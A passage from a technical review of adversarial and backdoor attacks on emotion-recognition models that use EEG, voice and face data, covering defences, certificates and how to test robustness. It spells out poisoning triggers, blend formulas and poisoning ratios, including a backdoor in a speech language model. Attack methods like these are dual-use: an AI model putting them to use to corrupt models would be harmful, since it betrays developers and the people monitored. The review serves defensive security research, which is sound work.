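Careful selection helps the attacker most against ShallowCNN, a small network that is harder to poison. Retraining weakens the attack, but very unevenly. For EEGNet, it cut the attack success rate to 22.0% on the flashing images but left it at 90.6% on one of the imagined-movement datasets. A developer who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell how well retraining had worked.

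An older method for recognising imagined movement, which summarises each recording by the strength of a few combinations of electrodes, resisted almost completely, with an attack success rate below 0.5%. This may not mean that simpler models are safer, because Jiang and colleagues added the same pulse to every electrode. In the 2020 preprint, the attack succeeded about 87% of the time against a similar method when the pulse was on only a tenth of the electrodes. That model was barely better than guessing on clean data, so the comparison is weak, but it is reason enough not to rely on the older method for protection.

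### Triggers without a pulse

A regular pulse repeated five times a second adds energy at 5, 10 and 15 cycles a second and so on, so a curator who compared contributors' frequency spectra might see the peaks. Later attacks try to make the trigger less obvious.

*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) uses a spatial filter as the trigger, and reports that it worked on three datasets from different kinds of brain-computer interface. The filter replaces each electrode's signal with a weighted mixture of several, for instance 95% of its own and 5% of a neighbour's. The model learns to react to the altered balance between electrodes, so no outside signal has to be added to the recording. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Professor X*, object that the method needs control over the training process, which someone who only supplies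 data doesn't have. When they adapted it to work without that control and to target several classes, it did no better than chance on emotion data with EEGNet, though their adaptation may have caused the failure.

Their own attack is the one that bears most directly on emotion recognition. They tested it on recordings of 15 people who watched films that made them happy, sad or neutral. The trigger for "happy" is a genuine happy recording. At selected electrodes and frequencies, the attacker blends its strength into other recordings:

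new strength = 0.2 × original + 0.8 × trigger

If the original recording has a strength of 10 at some frequency and the trigger has 5, the result is 6. In training, the attacker blends the happy trigger only into happy recordings, so every label stays correct and a specialist checking them would find nothing wrong. After training, blending the trigger into a sad recording makes the model classify it as happy.

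With EEGNet, the attack success rate was 85.7%. Liu and colleagues included recordings that already belonged to the target class, so a model that ignored the trigger and made no mistakes would score 33.3%. Even if the attack succeeded on all of those recordings, the trigger must have changed the answer to the chosen emotion in about 79% of the rest. On clean recordings, the poisoned model identified the correct emotion only 53.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the model trained without poison.

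It isn't clear how much of the data was poisoned, because the paper gives the rate for the same EEGNet results as 40% in one place and 10% in another. Both figures seem too high for a share of the whole training set, since all the poisoned data came from one of the 15 people. Evidently, one dishonest contributor was enough for the attack to work. The attack also got past four standard backdoor defences. In *Multi-Scale Shapley Adaptation Pruning*, Li, Yang and colleagues have since proposed a defence designed for EEG, which removes parts of the network.

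### A good test score proves nothing about the trigger

A developer who tests a poisoned model only on clean recordings will miss the backdoor, because the attacker has taken care to preserve the model's accuracy on clean data. Testing on more clean recordings would only measure that accuracy more precisely. The attack success rate would reveal the backdoor, but measuring it requires knowing the trigger, which could be a pulse, a filter or a blend of frequencies at any of dozens of electrodes.

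Testing a model on a held-out part of the same public dataset can even overstate its accuracy. Suppose 5% of the test recordings are poisoned, and the model labels 65% of clean recordings correctly and gives the attacker's false label to 90% of poisoned ones. The test counts those false labels as correct because they match the labels in the dataset. The measured accuracy is then 0.95 × 65% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 66%, slightly above the true 65%.

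Attackers can also hide triggers in hardware. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, describe malicious circuits that stay dormant until a particular signal arrives and may go unnoticed for years in millions of devices. Their remedies include auditing suppliers and accepting only software with a verified signature. A signature on training data doesn't protect a developer if the publisher is the attacker. Before training a model on public recordings, a developer therefore has to find out who made them and check each contributor's data for patterns that the body doesn't produce.

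## Emotion recognition from voice and face

Tampering with voice recordings and photographs can go unnoticed, even though people can inspect them more easily than EEG recordings. Few people check the thousands of clips in a training set, and many of the changes that fool a trained model are hard to hear or see.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024) built a typical speech emotion model. They cut recordings into three-second pieces and turned each piece into a spectrogram, a grid showing the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands at 261 successive moments. One network detects local patterns in the grid, and a second tracks how those patterns change over time. The last layer gives each of five emotions a probability, and the most probable one becomes the label. Many newer systems replace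 the spectrogram and the first network with an encoder pre-trained on large amounts of speech. Face models work in much the same way, but on pixels.

Most training recordings come from actors who read the same sentence with different emotions. Models therefore learn to recognise performed emotions, which may differ from what people feel.

### Altered speech

Facchinetti and colleagues trained separate models on German, Italian and English recordings and attacked each with seven methods. The table shows how often the models were still right under attack. Guessing at random among five emotions would be right about 20% of the time.

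| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| FGSM | White-box | 10.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% |
| Repeated FGSM | White-box | 6.7% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| DeepFool | White-box | 6.1% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | White-box | 6.9% | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| JSMA | White-box | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Pixel attack | Black-box | 54.7% | 36.4% | 32.2% |
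| Boundary attack | Black-box | 4.5% | 7.6% | 20.4% |

JSMA, the most effective method, finds the few grid cells that most influence the model's answer and changes only those. The boundary attack needs just the model's label. It starts from a recording so distorted that the model gets it wrong, then moves it back towards the original in small steps while the answer stays wrong.

Some of these changes were large. FGSM moved the average grid value by more than one standard deviation on the German recordings, as did the boundary attack on the English ones. The attacks also altered the spectrogram, which exists only inside the system. Listeners could usually tell that the resulting audio had been altered because it was quieter. Facchinetti and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Gong and Poellabauer that changed the sound wave itself. It raised the error rate of a model that distinguished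 two emotions from 16% to 48%, close to chance.

The newest encoders are no safer without a defence. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) attacked recordings that express one of four emotions by adding sound with at most a thousandth of the speech's energy to the sound wave. Because this limit applies to the whole clip and not to each sample, an attacker can concentrate the change in a short stretch.

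The defence by Mousavi and colleagues builds on the robust pre-training described earlier, which aims to stop an attack from moving an encoder's features far. A developer who uses one of these encoders combines the features from its layers and trains a linear classifier on the result. Mousavi and colleagues couldn't know which layers a later developer would use, so they first trained the encoder to give similar features for clean and attacked speech at every layer. They then trained the classifier to keep its decision boundaries far from the recordings' features. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

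| Encoder | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 67.5% → 0.8% | 64.0% → 29.6% |
| HuBERT | 68.9% → 0.9% | 65.5% → 32.7% |
| WavLM | 71.2% → 1.3% | 67.7% → 34.0% |

Protecting every layer accounted for most of the improvement. When Mousavi and colleagues protected only the last layer of Wav2Vec2, the model's accuracy under attack was 9.8%. Protecting all the layers raised this to 26.5%, and the wider margins added another three percentage points. A recording counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all four attacks, two of which targeted this defence.

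Guessing at random among the four emotions would be right 25% of the time, with or without an attack. Full adversarial training of Wav2Vec2 for this one task reached 38.7% accuracy under attack, but lowered accuracy on clean speech by about five points. The same defended encoder kept 67.4% accuracy on spoken commands, so emotion recognition is unusually hard to defend. A model that gets a third of clean recordings wrong probably has many others close to a decision boundary, where a small change to the audio is enough to alter the answer. The attack was weaker when its noise was shaped to be hard to hear, and the defended Wav2Vec2 model was then right 45.8% of the time.

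### A face model small enough for a wristband

In *Towards secure private and trustworthy human-centric embedded machine learning*, Butt, Qayyum and colleagues (2022) studied a face model for devices with little memory. It sorts photographs into seven classes, such as happy, angry and neutral, and compression shrank it from 6.4 to as little as 0.55 megabytes. Compressed models like this are hard to reverse-engineer, so earlier researchers had mostly relied on transfer attacks. Butt and colleagues extracted the parameters from the compressed file and rebuilt the model so that they could compute its gradients, which made white-box attacks possible. Storing the model on a device therefore doesn't hide its parameters from someone who has the file.

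The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. All three attacks cut accuracy from about 91% to 0% on both the original model and the compressed ones.

Butt and colleagues tested a defence that rounds each pixel to one of a few possible values before the model sees it. In the most extreme version, values below 0.5 become 0 and values above it become 1, so a pixel at 0.18 can move between 0.17 and 0.19 without any effect. Rounding raised accuracy under the PGD attack from 0% to about 50%. However, a pixel that moves from 0.495 to 0.505 jumps from 0 to 1, so an attacker who looks for pixels near the threshold can turn a tiny change into the largest one possible. Butt and colleagues adapted their attacks to the rounding by letting the gradient pass through it as if it weren't there, but this gives the attacker only a rough guide to which pixels will flip.

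Rounding also lowers accuracy on images that nobody has attacked. In the extreme version, accuracy on these clean images was 37%, or 66% with extra training on rounded images. Accuracy fell most for people with dark skin. Their faces had less contrast in the photographs, so rounding merged more of the neighbouring values that separate an eye or a lip from the skin around it. Butt and colleagues caution that lighting and background may have contributed. If the effect is real, this defence makes a device safer on average but less reliable for people with dark skin.

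The same study planted a backdoor by adding a small red square to the corner of 3% of the training images and labelling them "happy". The model then classified about 87% of other faces as "happy" when the square was added. Extreme rounding cut this to about 60%, partly because it makes the red square harder to distinguish from the ordinary corners of correctly labelled photographs.

Research on trustworthy face models often doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FG 2025 TrustFAA Workshop*, invited papers on fairness, privacy and robustness to real-world variation, but their example topics don't mention such attacks.

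### Poisoning with a synthetic voice

To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs a trigger that is easy to add to many training clips and to reproduce later. In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) used a snippet of speech that a text-to-speech program generated in a neutral voice. The snippet is about a tenth as long as an average clip. The attacker mixes it into a clip about four-fifths of the way through and relabels the clip "angry".

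Huang and colleagues tested this on four collections of emotional speech and four encoders: WavLM, wav2vec 2.0, data2vec and UniSpeech-SAT. Across all 16 combinations, average accuracy on clean recordings fell from 86.99% to 84.63%. The table shows the results for each collection, and its last column averages the paper's separate results for the four encoders.

| Collection | Language | Emotions | Fall in clean accuracy | Attack success, as stated | Attack success, recalculated |
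|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAD | Arabic | 3 | 0.05 points | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| CaFE | French | 7 | 2.83 points | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| CASIA | Mandarin | 6 | 1.98 points | 53.1% | 47.2% |
| JL Corpus | English | 10 | 4.60 points | 82.8% | 78.7% |

The stated averages are all higher than the separate results support, by up to six points. The averages for each encoder do match those results, and range from 63.4% for WavLM to 78.3% for UniSpeech-SAT.

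A bigger problem is that the attacker had to control much of the training data. In their abstract, Huang and colleagues claim high success "under low poisoning ratios", but every success rate in the table comes from models trained on data that was 60% poisoned. They show how success varies with the share of poisoned data only for the English collection, where wav2vec 2.0 passed 80% success when about 40% of the clips were poisoned, data2vec needed about 50%, and the other two encoders needed more.

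Huang and colleagues averaged clean accuracy over all poisoning levels from 10% to 60%, while the success rates are for 60% alone. Accuracy on the English collection fell as the share of poisoned data rose, so the average drop of 2.36 points probably understates the loss at 60%, where the attack worked best.

The success rate also counts clips that were angry to begin with. If the six emotions in the Mandarin collection were equally common, a perfect model without a backdoor would score 16.7%. If the attack succeeded on every angry clip, a score of 47.2% would mean the trigger worked on only about 37% of the others. The Arabic collection has only three emotions, which helps explain its high score.

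Huang and colleagues break down one example by emotion, for the French collection and wav2vec 2.0, and it doesn't fit the other results. A clean model was right on about 81% of clips with the trigger, so the trigger does little by itself. The poisoned model was right on only 2.0%, averaged over the seven emotions. A model that always answered "angry" would average 14%, because it would get every angry clip right. The trigger therefore seems to have scattered the answers here across several wrong emotions instead of turning them all into anger.

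An attacker who controls 60% of a training set is more likely to be its publisher, or an insider at the company that collects it, than one contributor among many. Even that attacker would depend on the developer never counting the labels, because relabelling 60% of the clips as "angry" in a collection with six equally common emotions would make two-thirds of the set "angry".

The study also tests synthetic speech less fully than its title suggests. Only the snippet was synthetic, and the attacker mixed it into existing recordings. An easier attack, in which a program generates thousands of complete clips in different voices, remains untested. Huang and colleagues call the trigger imperceptible but report no listening test. They do show that all four encoders can learn a trigger made from a synthetic voice, often with little loss of accuracy on clean speech.

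### A smaller dose and a second-hand encoder

In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) needed far less poisoned data. They attacked a speech language model, which can answer written questions such as what emotion a speaker is expressing. The model consists of a speech encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. They added a typewriter click to 7.5% of the training data and labelled those clips "angry". The click lasted about a fifth of a second, was as loud as the speech and was placed at random.

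The click then made the system label 74.1% of clips "angry" with one encoder and up to 99.4% with another. This is much better evidence than the synthetic-voice study provides that an attacker who controls a modest share of the data can succeed. However, anyone who listened to the poisoned clips would hear the click, but might take it for background noise.

Fortier and colleagues then froze the poisoned encoder's parameters and trained the other two parts on clean data, as a developer who had downloaded the encoder might do. The emotion backdoor still worked 63.5% of the time. The backdoors for transcription, age and gender failed in the same test.

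They suggest that the ambiguity of emotion explains the difference. A clean example labelled "male" directly contradicts a backdoor that makes the model output "female". But a clip labelled "fear" could also pass for anger, so training on clean data does less to remove the false link. Emotion models may therefore be harder to clean than other speech models.

### Controlling who supplies the data

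A developer can record who made each clip, who labelled it and who has handled it since. A digital fingerprint of each file reveals later changes but, like a signature, doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. The records are most useful after a developer finds a suspicious clip, because the developer can use them to find everything else from the same source, remove it all and retrain the model. Fortier and colleagues' result means that the records should also cover downloaded encoders.

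The developer can also limit how much training data any one person contributes. The attacks in this section and the last one needed between 1% and 60% of the training data. With a limit of 1% per person, an attacker would need eight identities instead of one to plant the typewriter backdoor at the tested level.

Synthetic speech could matter most here, because one person with a text-to-speech program can pretend to be eight speakers. The limit therefore has to apply to people whose identity the developer has verified. It also works only for large collections. The Italian recordings that Facchinetti and colleagues used come from six actors, so each supplies about 17% of the data, and many EEG collections are small too. There seem to be no published tests of either measure on speech or biosignals, so the case for them rests on this arithmetic.

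### Screening recordings and labels

*Pmeta-TLA* (2026) notes that programs for rating speech quality can tell some poisoned clips from clean ones. It therefore uses a change in the timbre of the voice as its trigger, so that the clips still sound natural.

Other methods look inside a trained model. One, activation clustering, sorts all the clips that share a label into two groups by their features, on the theory that the poisoned clips will form their own group. When Fortier and colleagues tried this on their poisoned models, it failed for every task. In most cases it separated men from women, because the speaker's gender had a stronger effect on the features than the click did. Sorting the clips into four groups did isolate the poisoned ones, but the researchers found that number by trial and error, and a defender wouldn't know how many groups to use. Another of the four groups for "angry"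 consisted mostly of people saying "It's eleven o'clock", so a defender could easily have deleted the wrong group.

*TrojanTime* (2025), which deals with sensor recordings and similar time series, selects the recordings that produce the strongest response in the network's later layers, treats them as poisoned, and trains the model to unlearn them. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, selecting the top 5% was enough. But a 5% cutoff selects recordings even when none are poisoned, and in a health monitor these may be the rare and severe cases.

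Most of the attacks so far put a false label on a real recording, so the developer can also ask new listeners to label a sample of the clips and investigate any disagreement. But listeners sometimes disagree with correct labels too. When volunteers checked the Italian recordings, they recognised the intended emotion 80% of the time.

In a set of 10,000 clips with 750 poisoned ones, a listener of that skill would dispute about 1,850 correct labels (20% of 9,250). Fewer than a third of the disputed clips would then be poisoned, even if the listener caught every poisoned one. Asking three listeners and investigating only the clips they all dispute would cut the number of correctly labelled clips investigated to about 74 if the listeners' mistakes were independent. The number would be higher in practice because some clips are ambiguous to everyone. An attack that leaves the labels correct, as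 one of the EEG attacks did, would produce no conflicts between the labels and what listeners hear.

Another approach is to assume that the data may be poisoned and make training less sensitive to the poisoned samples. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024) applies this idea to sensor-type data. According to *TimeGuard* (2026), most such defences come from work on images, and researchers have barely explored how well they work on time series.

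### Searching the trained model for triggers

A developer with access to a finished model can search for a backdoor directly. For each label, a program looks for the smallest change that turns every recording into that label. If "sad", "happy" and "fear" all need large changes but a faint click is enough for "angry", the click is probably a trigger. This search works best when the trigger is small and added to the recording, but a backdoor may respond to a room's echo or a change in the tone of voice, which alters the whole recording. Emotion models also have few labels, so it is hard to tell whether the change one label needs is unusually small. The Arabic collection has three emotions, so the program could compare each label with only two others.

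Defenders who can't see inside the model can instead test each incoming recording. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes two kinds of changes to the recording. The first is mixing it with other speech, which would normally change the model's answer. If the answer stays the same, a trigger may be overriding everything else in the recording. The second is a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding slight noise or an echo. If the answer changes anyway, the alteration may have broken a delicate trigger. A detector that has learned how the model responds to clean recordings then combines the results of 26 such tests per recording.

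Wang and colleagues tested seven triggers on a model that identifies speakers. The STEP detector missed 4.5% of recordings with triggers and wrongly flagged 4.5% of clean ones, at the setting that makes the two error rates equal. Three detectors borrowed from image recognition failed. One relies on the trigger getting stronger when the input is amplified, but audio systems usually adjust every recording to the same volume first. Another blanks out short stretches of the recording, which doesn't help when the trigger runs through all of it. A fourth detector worked well on triggers made of added sounds but much worse on echoes and changes in emotional tone.

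Because triggers are rare, a detector with an error rate of 4.5% would raise mostly false alarms. If one recording in 1,000 contained a trigger, 100,000 recordings would give about 95 correct alarms and 4,500 false ones. A company could use them to choose recordings for further checks, but could hardly reject every flagged recording.

Wang and colleagues tested speaker and command recognition. Emotion recognition is likely to be harder, because playing a clip slightly faster may make a calm voice sound agitated even though the words and the speaker remain recognisable. The emotion label could then change correctly, and STEP would count the change as a sign of a trigger. *SpeechGuard* (2026), another defence that works on incoming recordings, also describes a shortage of backdoor defences designed for speech. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, a 2025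 survey, lists several audio defences that clean up the recording or remove parts of the network, and warns that they must not harm clean recordings.

### Retraining on trusted data

A developer who suspects a backdoor can continue training the model on data from a trusted source, but the results vary widely. In *Fake the Real* (2023), this retraining halved the effect of a backdoor in a model that recognised spoken commands, but did little to weaken one in a model that recognised speakers, even after 20 passes through the clean data. Results were equally uneven in the EEG experiments described earlier.

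A backdoor's survival also depends on which parts of the system the developer retrains. The backdoor that worked 63.5% of the time did so after every part except the encoder was trained on clean data. Fortier and colleagues tested the reverse precaution, keeping a clean encoder fixed while the other parts learned from poisoned data, and the emotion backdoor still worked 91.0% of the time.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether retraining has worked, so it is safer to start again from an encoder of known origin and leave out all data from the suspect source. This is possible only if the developer has kept a record of where everything came from.

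## A brain-signal decoder that passes its certificate and still fails

Most of the defences described so far rest on experiments, which can only show that the attacks tried didn't work. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee about how a model behaves for every change to its input within a stated budget, including changes nobody has tried. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, reports an EEG decoder that met such a guarantee for all nine people tested, even though an attack with the same budget cut its average accuracy from 59.4% to 33.7%.

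The nine people had imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue. Bindra trained decoders on each person's first session and tested them on a second from another day. One decoder was EEGNet, with only 2,484 parameters. The other two were classical decoders that end in a linear classifier, like those Meng and colleagues poisoned. CSP+LDA uses one frequency range and FBCSP+LDA uses eight. Bindra attacked with 40-step PGD from two starting points. The table gives average accuracy, and guessing would score 25%.

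| Budget ε | EEGNet | CSP+LDA | FBCSP+LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.4% | 58.6% | 61.7% |
| 0.05 | 53.7% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| 0.10 | 48.5% | 45.3% | 52.3% |
| 0.25 | 33.7% | 25.1% | 37.3% |
| 0.50 | 17.2% | 6.8% | 18.3% |
| 1.00 | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

The 25.7% drop that Bindra reports for EEGNet at ε = 0.25 is in percentage points. That is a loss of about 43% relative to the answers EEGNet got right before the attack.

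### How far the scores can move

The decoder gives each of the four movements a score, and the highest score wins. Bindra's certificate uses the Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the network can magnify a change in its input. If the attacker's change δ has a length of at most ε, then

‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖ ≤ L·ε

where m(x) is the list of scores for the recording x, and the bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. Bindra doesn't give the value of L, but suppose it is 50. With ε at 0.25, the scores can move by at most 12.5. If the winning score leads by 2, that limit is useless, because a much smaller movement can put another label in front.

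Passing the check at every budget shows only that Bindra calculated L correctly, because if L is an upper limit, the inequality holds for every network, however fragile.

Protecting the label takes a stricter condition. The attacker does best by lowering the winning score and raising the runner-up by the same amount. If the scores can move by Lε in total, each of these two can move by Lε/√2, and the gap between them closes by twice that. The label is therefore safe if

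lead > √2·L·ε

With L at 50 and ε at 0.25, the lead would have to exceed 17.7. With the same L, a lead of 2 is safe only up to an ε of about 0.028. Protecting that lead at an ε of 0.25 would require an L below 5.7. The ECG network built by Chen, Si and colleagues holds L at 1, but only in its last stage.

Bindra applied this condition too, and no recording met it at any budget above zero. At ε = 0.05 the required lead is only about 0.07 × L, so L must have been at least 14 times the largest lead in the data.

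This makes the paper's title misleading. On the usual definition, a classifier is certifiably robust at an input if its answer is guaranteed to stay the same for every change within the budget. EEGNet never had that guarantee, and the stricter test correctly did not certify it. The study is good evidence against presenting a limit on how far the scores can move as proof of safety, as a manufacturer might be tempted to do, but not against certificates that protect the label. Bindra partly concedes this, calling the result "a gap, not a contradiction" and attributing part of it to a loose value of L.

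The looseness comes from multiplying a separate limit for each layer. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can magnify a change by 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every change as it was. Real networks have more layers, and the error multiplies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call such limits very loose for networks expressive enough to do hard tasks. Tighter methods compute limits that hold only near one recording. One of them, interval bound propagation, replaces each input value with a range and calculates the range each layer can produce. For example, multiplying an input between 0.9 and 1.1 by a weight of 2 gives a value between 1.8 and 2.2. EEGNet is small enough to make these methods promising, but Bindra leaves them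 for future work.

Accuracy falls for all three decoders, but the paper treats neither classical decoder as certified. The classical results therefore show only that simple decoders are fragile too. They don't support Bindra's further claim that the gap between certificate and accuracy persists across all three.

The size of the attack is also unclear. Bindra checked the certificate with changes of limited Euclidean length, but doesn't state how PGD measured ε. A four-second recording from 22 electrodes at 250 samples a second contains 22,000 values. If the attack could change each value by 0.25, the total length could reach 37, and a certificate for a length of 0.25 would not cover it. If 0.25 was the total length, the average change was roughly 0.0017 standard deviations per value. The second reading seems likelier, because the transfer attack in *SW-ProxyCE*, with 0.1 per sample, lowered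 EEG models' scores by about 23 points without any knowledge of their parameters, while Bindra's white-box attack at 0.1 lowered EEGNet's by 11.

### Certified and wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that even a tight certificate measures only the distance to the nearest change that would alter the answer, whether or not the answer is right. If an attacker has already altered a recording so that the decoder reads "left hand" as "right hand", the certificate may guarantee that the false answer is stable. Their extreme case is a useless classifier that gives the same answer to everything and so earns a certificate for every input.

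They add that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and advise developers to show certificates only to people with trusted access. They conclude that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security.

That seems too harsh for testing before release, when the developer knows the correct labels and can measure certified accuracy, the share of recordings that are both classified correctly and certified. Accuracy cannot fall below this share under any attack within the budget. The objection is much stronger for a device in use, where nobody knows the correct label. EEGNet misclassified about 41% of Bindra's recordings before any attack, and a certificate for one of those would only have guaranteed that the classification stayed wrong.

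A certificate also applies only to the kind of change it was computed for. A certificate for small additions to each sample doesn't cover a backdoor or a redrawn heartbeat, and it doesn't guarantee privacy. In a separate experiment, Bindra trained a network to recognise four emotions from EEG and then tried to identify the person from its internal features. In a later session, a linear classifier picked the right person out of 15 candidates 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Removing the 12 directions in the features that best separated the people lowered this rate by 18 percentage points without hurting emotion recognition.

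### Voting under noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for the label without calculating L for the network. Cohen and colleagues wrap an existing classifier in a vote. The system makes many copies of the recording, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up, no change shorter than R can alter the result:

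R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 0.9 into 1.28, 0.5 into 0 and 0.1 into −1.28. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

The proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier that is easiest to overturn among all those that label 90% of the noisy copies "left hand". This classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. The original recording then lies 1.28σ, or 0.32, from the boundary. If the attacker moves the recording halfway to the boundary, 74% of the copies still fall on the correct side. At 0.32 the vote is tied. Any other classifier with the same votes does at least as well, so the proof holds whatever network is inside.

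In practice, the system has to estimate pA by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, it can be 99.9% confident only that pA is above about 0.87, which cuts R to 0.28. Even if all 1,000 agree, R is no more than about 0.62. A wristband would have to run its model 1,000 times for each answer. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also produce false certificates. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which this happens and proposes a corrected method.

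A radius of 0.32 is small compared with published EEG attacks. An attack that can change each of 22,000 values by up to 0.1 can reach a total length of almost 15, about 46 times that radius. Increasing σ enlarges the radius but obscures more of the signal. On a large set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of answers at a radius of 0.5 with a classifier that was right 67% of the time. At a radius of 3 they certified 12%, and overall accuracy fell to 44%. Larger photographs tolerate more noise, and longer recordings of a steady rhythm might too. The developer would first have to train EEGNet on noisy recordings, because noise at a severity of 0.25 cut an ordinary EEGNet's accuracy to 43.3% in Bindra's tests.

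Smoothing has rarely been tested on signals from the body. In the ECG comparison by Jia and Liao, it was less robust to attack than adversarial training. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certificate Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, tested it on three sets of motion recordings, one set of sensor readings and two sets of artificial or simulated signals, but not on ECG or EEG. On one motion set, PGD with a total length of 1 made an ordinary network wrong 67% of the time and a smoothed one 32%. On the sensor readings, the same attack succeeded against the smoothed network 96% of the time. Their own method, which hides a different tenth of the samples in each of five passes and averages the results, lowered this to 84%.

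Their sensor results also show that a large certified radius can be misleading. As the noise level σ rose from 0.1 to 1.6, the average certified radius of one network grew from 0.14 to 3.2, while its accuracy fell from 82.1% to 54.8%. At the two highest noise levels, every variant scored between about 54% and 57%, as expected if they had mostly learned to give the most common label. That is close to the constant classifier that Cullen and colleagues warn about, which has a large certified radius because its output never changes.

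### How to test a defence

Without a useful certificate, a developer has to test a defence by attacking it, and weak attacks make the defence look stronger than it is. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) used the same imagined-movement data as Bindra, turned into images, along with recordings from people receiving treatment for depression. Its network was right 88.2% of the time on clean recordings and 99.9% to 100% of the time under attack. Another network in the study rose from 47.7% on clean recordings to as much as 99.4% under attack.

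An effective attack doesn't raise accuracy, because the attacker could always leave the recording unchanged. Chowdhury and Hossain attribute the increase to the images, consistent training and the averaging of several networks. A more likely explanation is that the attack revealed the correct label. They describe PGD but report results only for FGSM, which uses the correct label to compute its single step. A network trained on recordings altered this way can learn to identify the label from the change. The test also used recordings from people who were in the training data.

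*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a checklist for avoiding such mistakes. Its items include stating exactly what the attacker can do, reporting clean accuracy, not relying on FGSM, trying attacks the model never saw in training and checking that more attack steps would not have done more damage. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) works through the checklist item by item. The checklist comes with a warning that completely ineffective defences may pass every item, and that some of the strongest known defences don't.

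The most common trap is a defence that hides its gradient. The model still makes mistakes close to the original recording, but the gradient no longer points towards them, so PGD fails to find them and the defence looks strong. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes how researchers sorted these defences into three kinds and bypassed each. Rounding the input makes the gradient useless, so the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Random noise changes the gradient every time, so the attacker averages it over many tries. Very deep calculations can make the gradient vanish or explode, so the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables.

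Researchers keep making this mistake. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, studying how each worked and then designing an attack for it. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), two existing tests would have shown that the original evaluation of that defence was untrustworthy. One was to plot the loss around an input, which revealed so many spikes and dips that PGD was unlikely to succeed.

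An easily checked warning sign of a false defence is that an attack without gradients beats one with them, since the extra knowledge should help the attacker. *Keep It Real* (2025) found this pattern in one of two defences that compress an image and rebuild it. That defence did well against attacks using gradients computed through it but failed against black-box attacks. The other lost only a little accuracy under any of the attacks, and those using true gradients were the strongest or nearly the strongest, as expected with a real defence.

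AutoAttack implements part of this advice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a package of three gradient-based attacks and one that only queries the model, all with fixed settings. This makes it a good minimum test, but it can't adapt to a new defence, particularly one that adds an alarm.

In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) ran two seizure detectors several times on each recording with random parts of the network switched off. Ordinary false alarms came back in 76% of the runs for one detector and at least 95% for the other, while false alarms created by stronger FGSM attacks came back in only 1% to 11%. A developer could reject any alarm that doesn't repeat, but an adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many random versions of the network to look for a false alarm that does. Until someone has tried that attack,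 the figures provide little evidence that the defence is secure.

Testing several budgets is necessary because a single one can miss a steep drop in accuracy. At ε = 0.05, for example, Bindra's EEGNet loses less than six points and looks fairly robust. Accuracy should also approach zero as the budget becomes very large, as it did for EEGNet. If it doesn't, the attack is probably broken.

Biosignal detectors should also be tested on new people, preferably from another source. Mohammadi and Zarei excluded every dataset that a detector had used in training. The best detector scored an F1 of 0.71 on new patients from the collection it had learned from, but 0.46 on a different collection. Results under attack should also be read alongside clean results. The detector whose score fell least under attack, by at most 0.14, had scored only 0.36 on that different collection before the attack. It also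 decides by majority vote among five networks, which may hide the gradient.

### Loose electrodes and deliberate attacks

Some researchers think the field worries too much about attackers and too little about sweat and loose electrodes. With Bindra's study, we can compare the two on one decoder. The table shows EEGNet's accuracy after faults that can occur without an attacker.

| Fault | Accuracy |
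|---|---|
| None | 59.4% |
| A tenth of channels lost | 43.8% |
| A quarter of channels lost | 35.0% |
| Half of channels lost | 30.7% |
| Random noise, severity 0.10 | 56.8% |
| Random noise, severity 0.25 | 43.3% |
| Random noise, severity 0.50 | 28.5% |
| Recording shifted by 32 samples | 57.7% |

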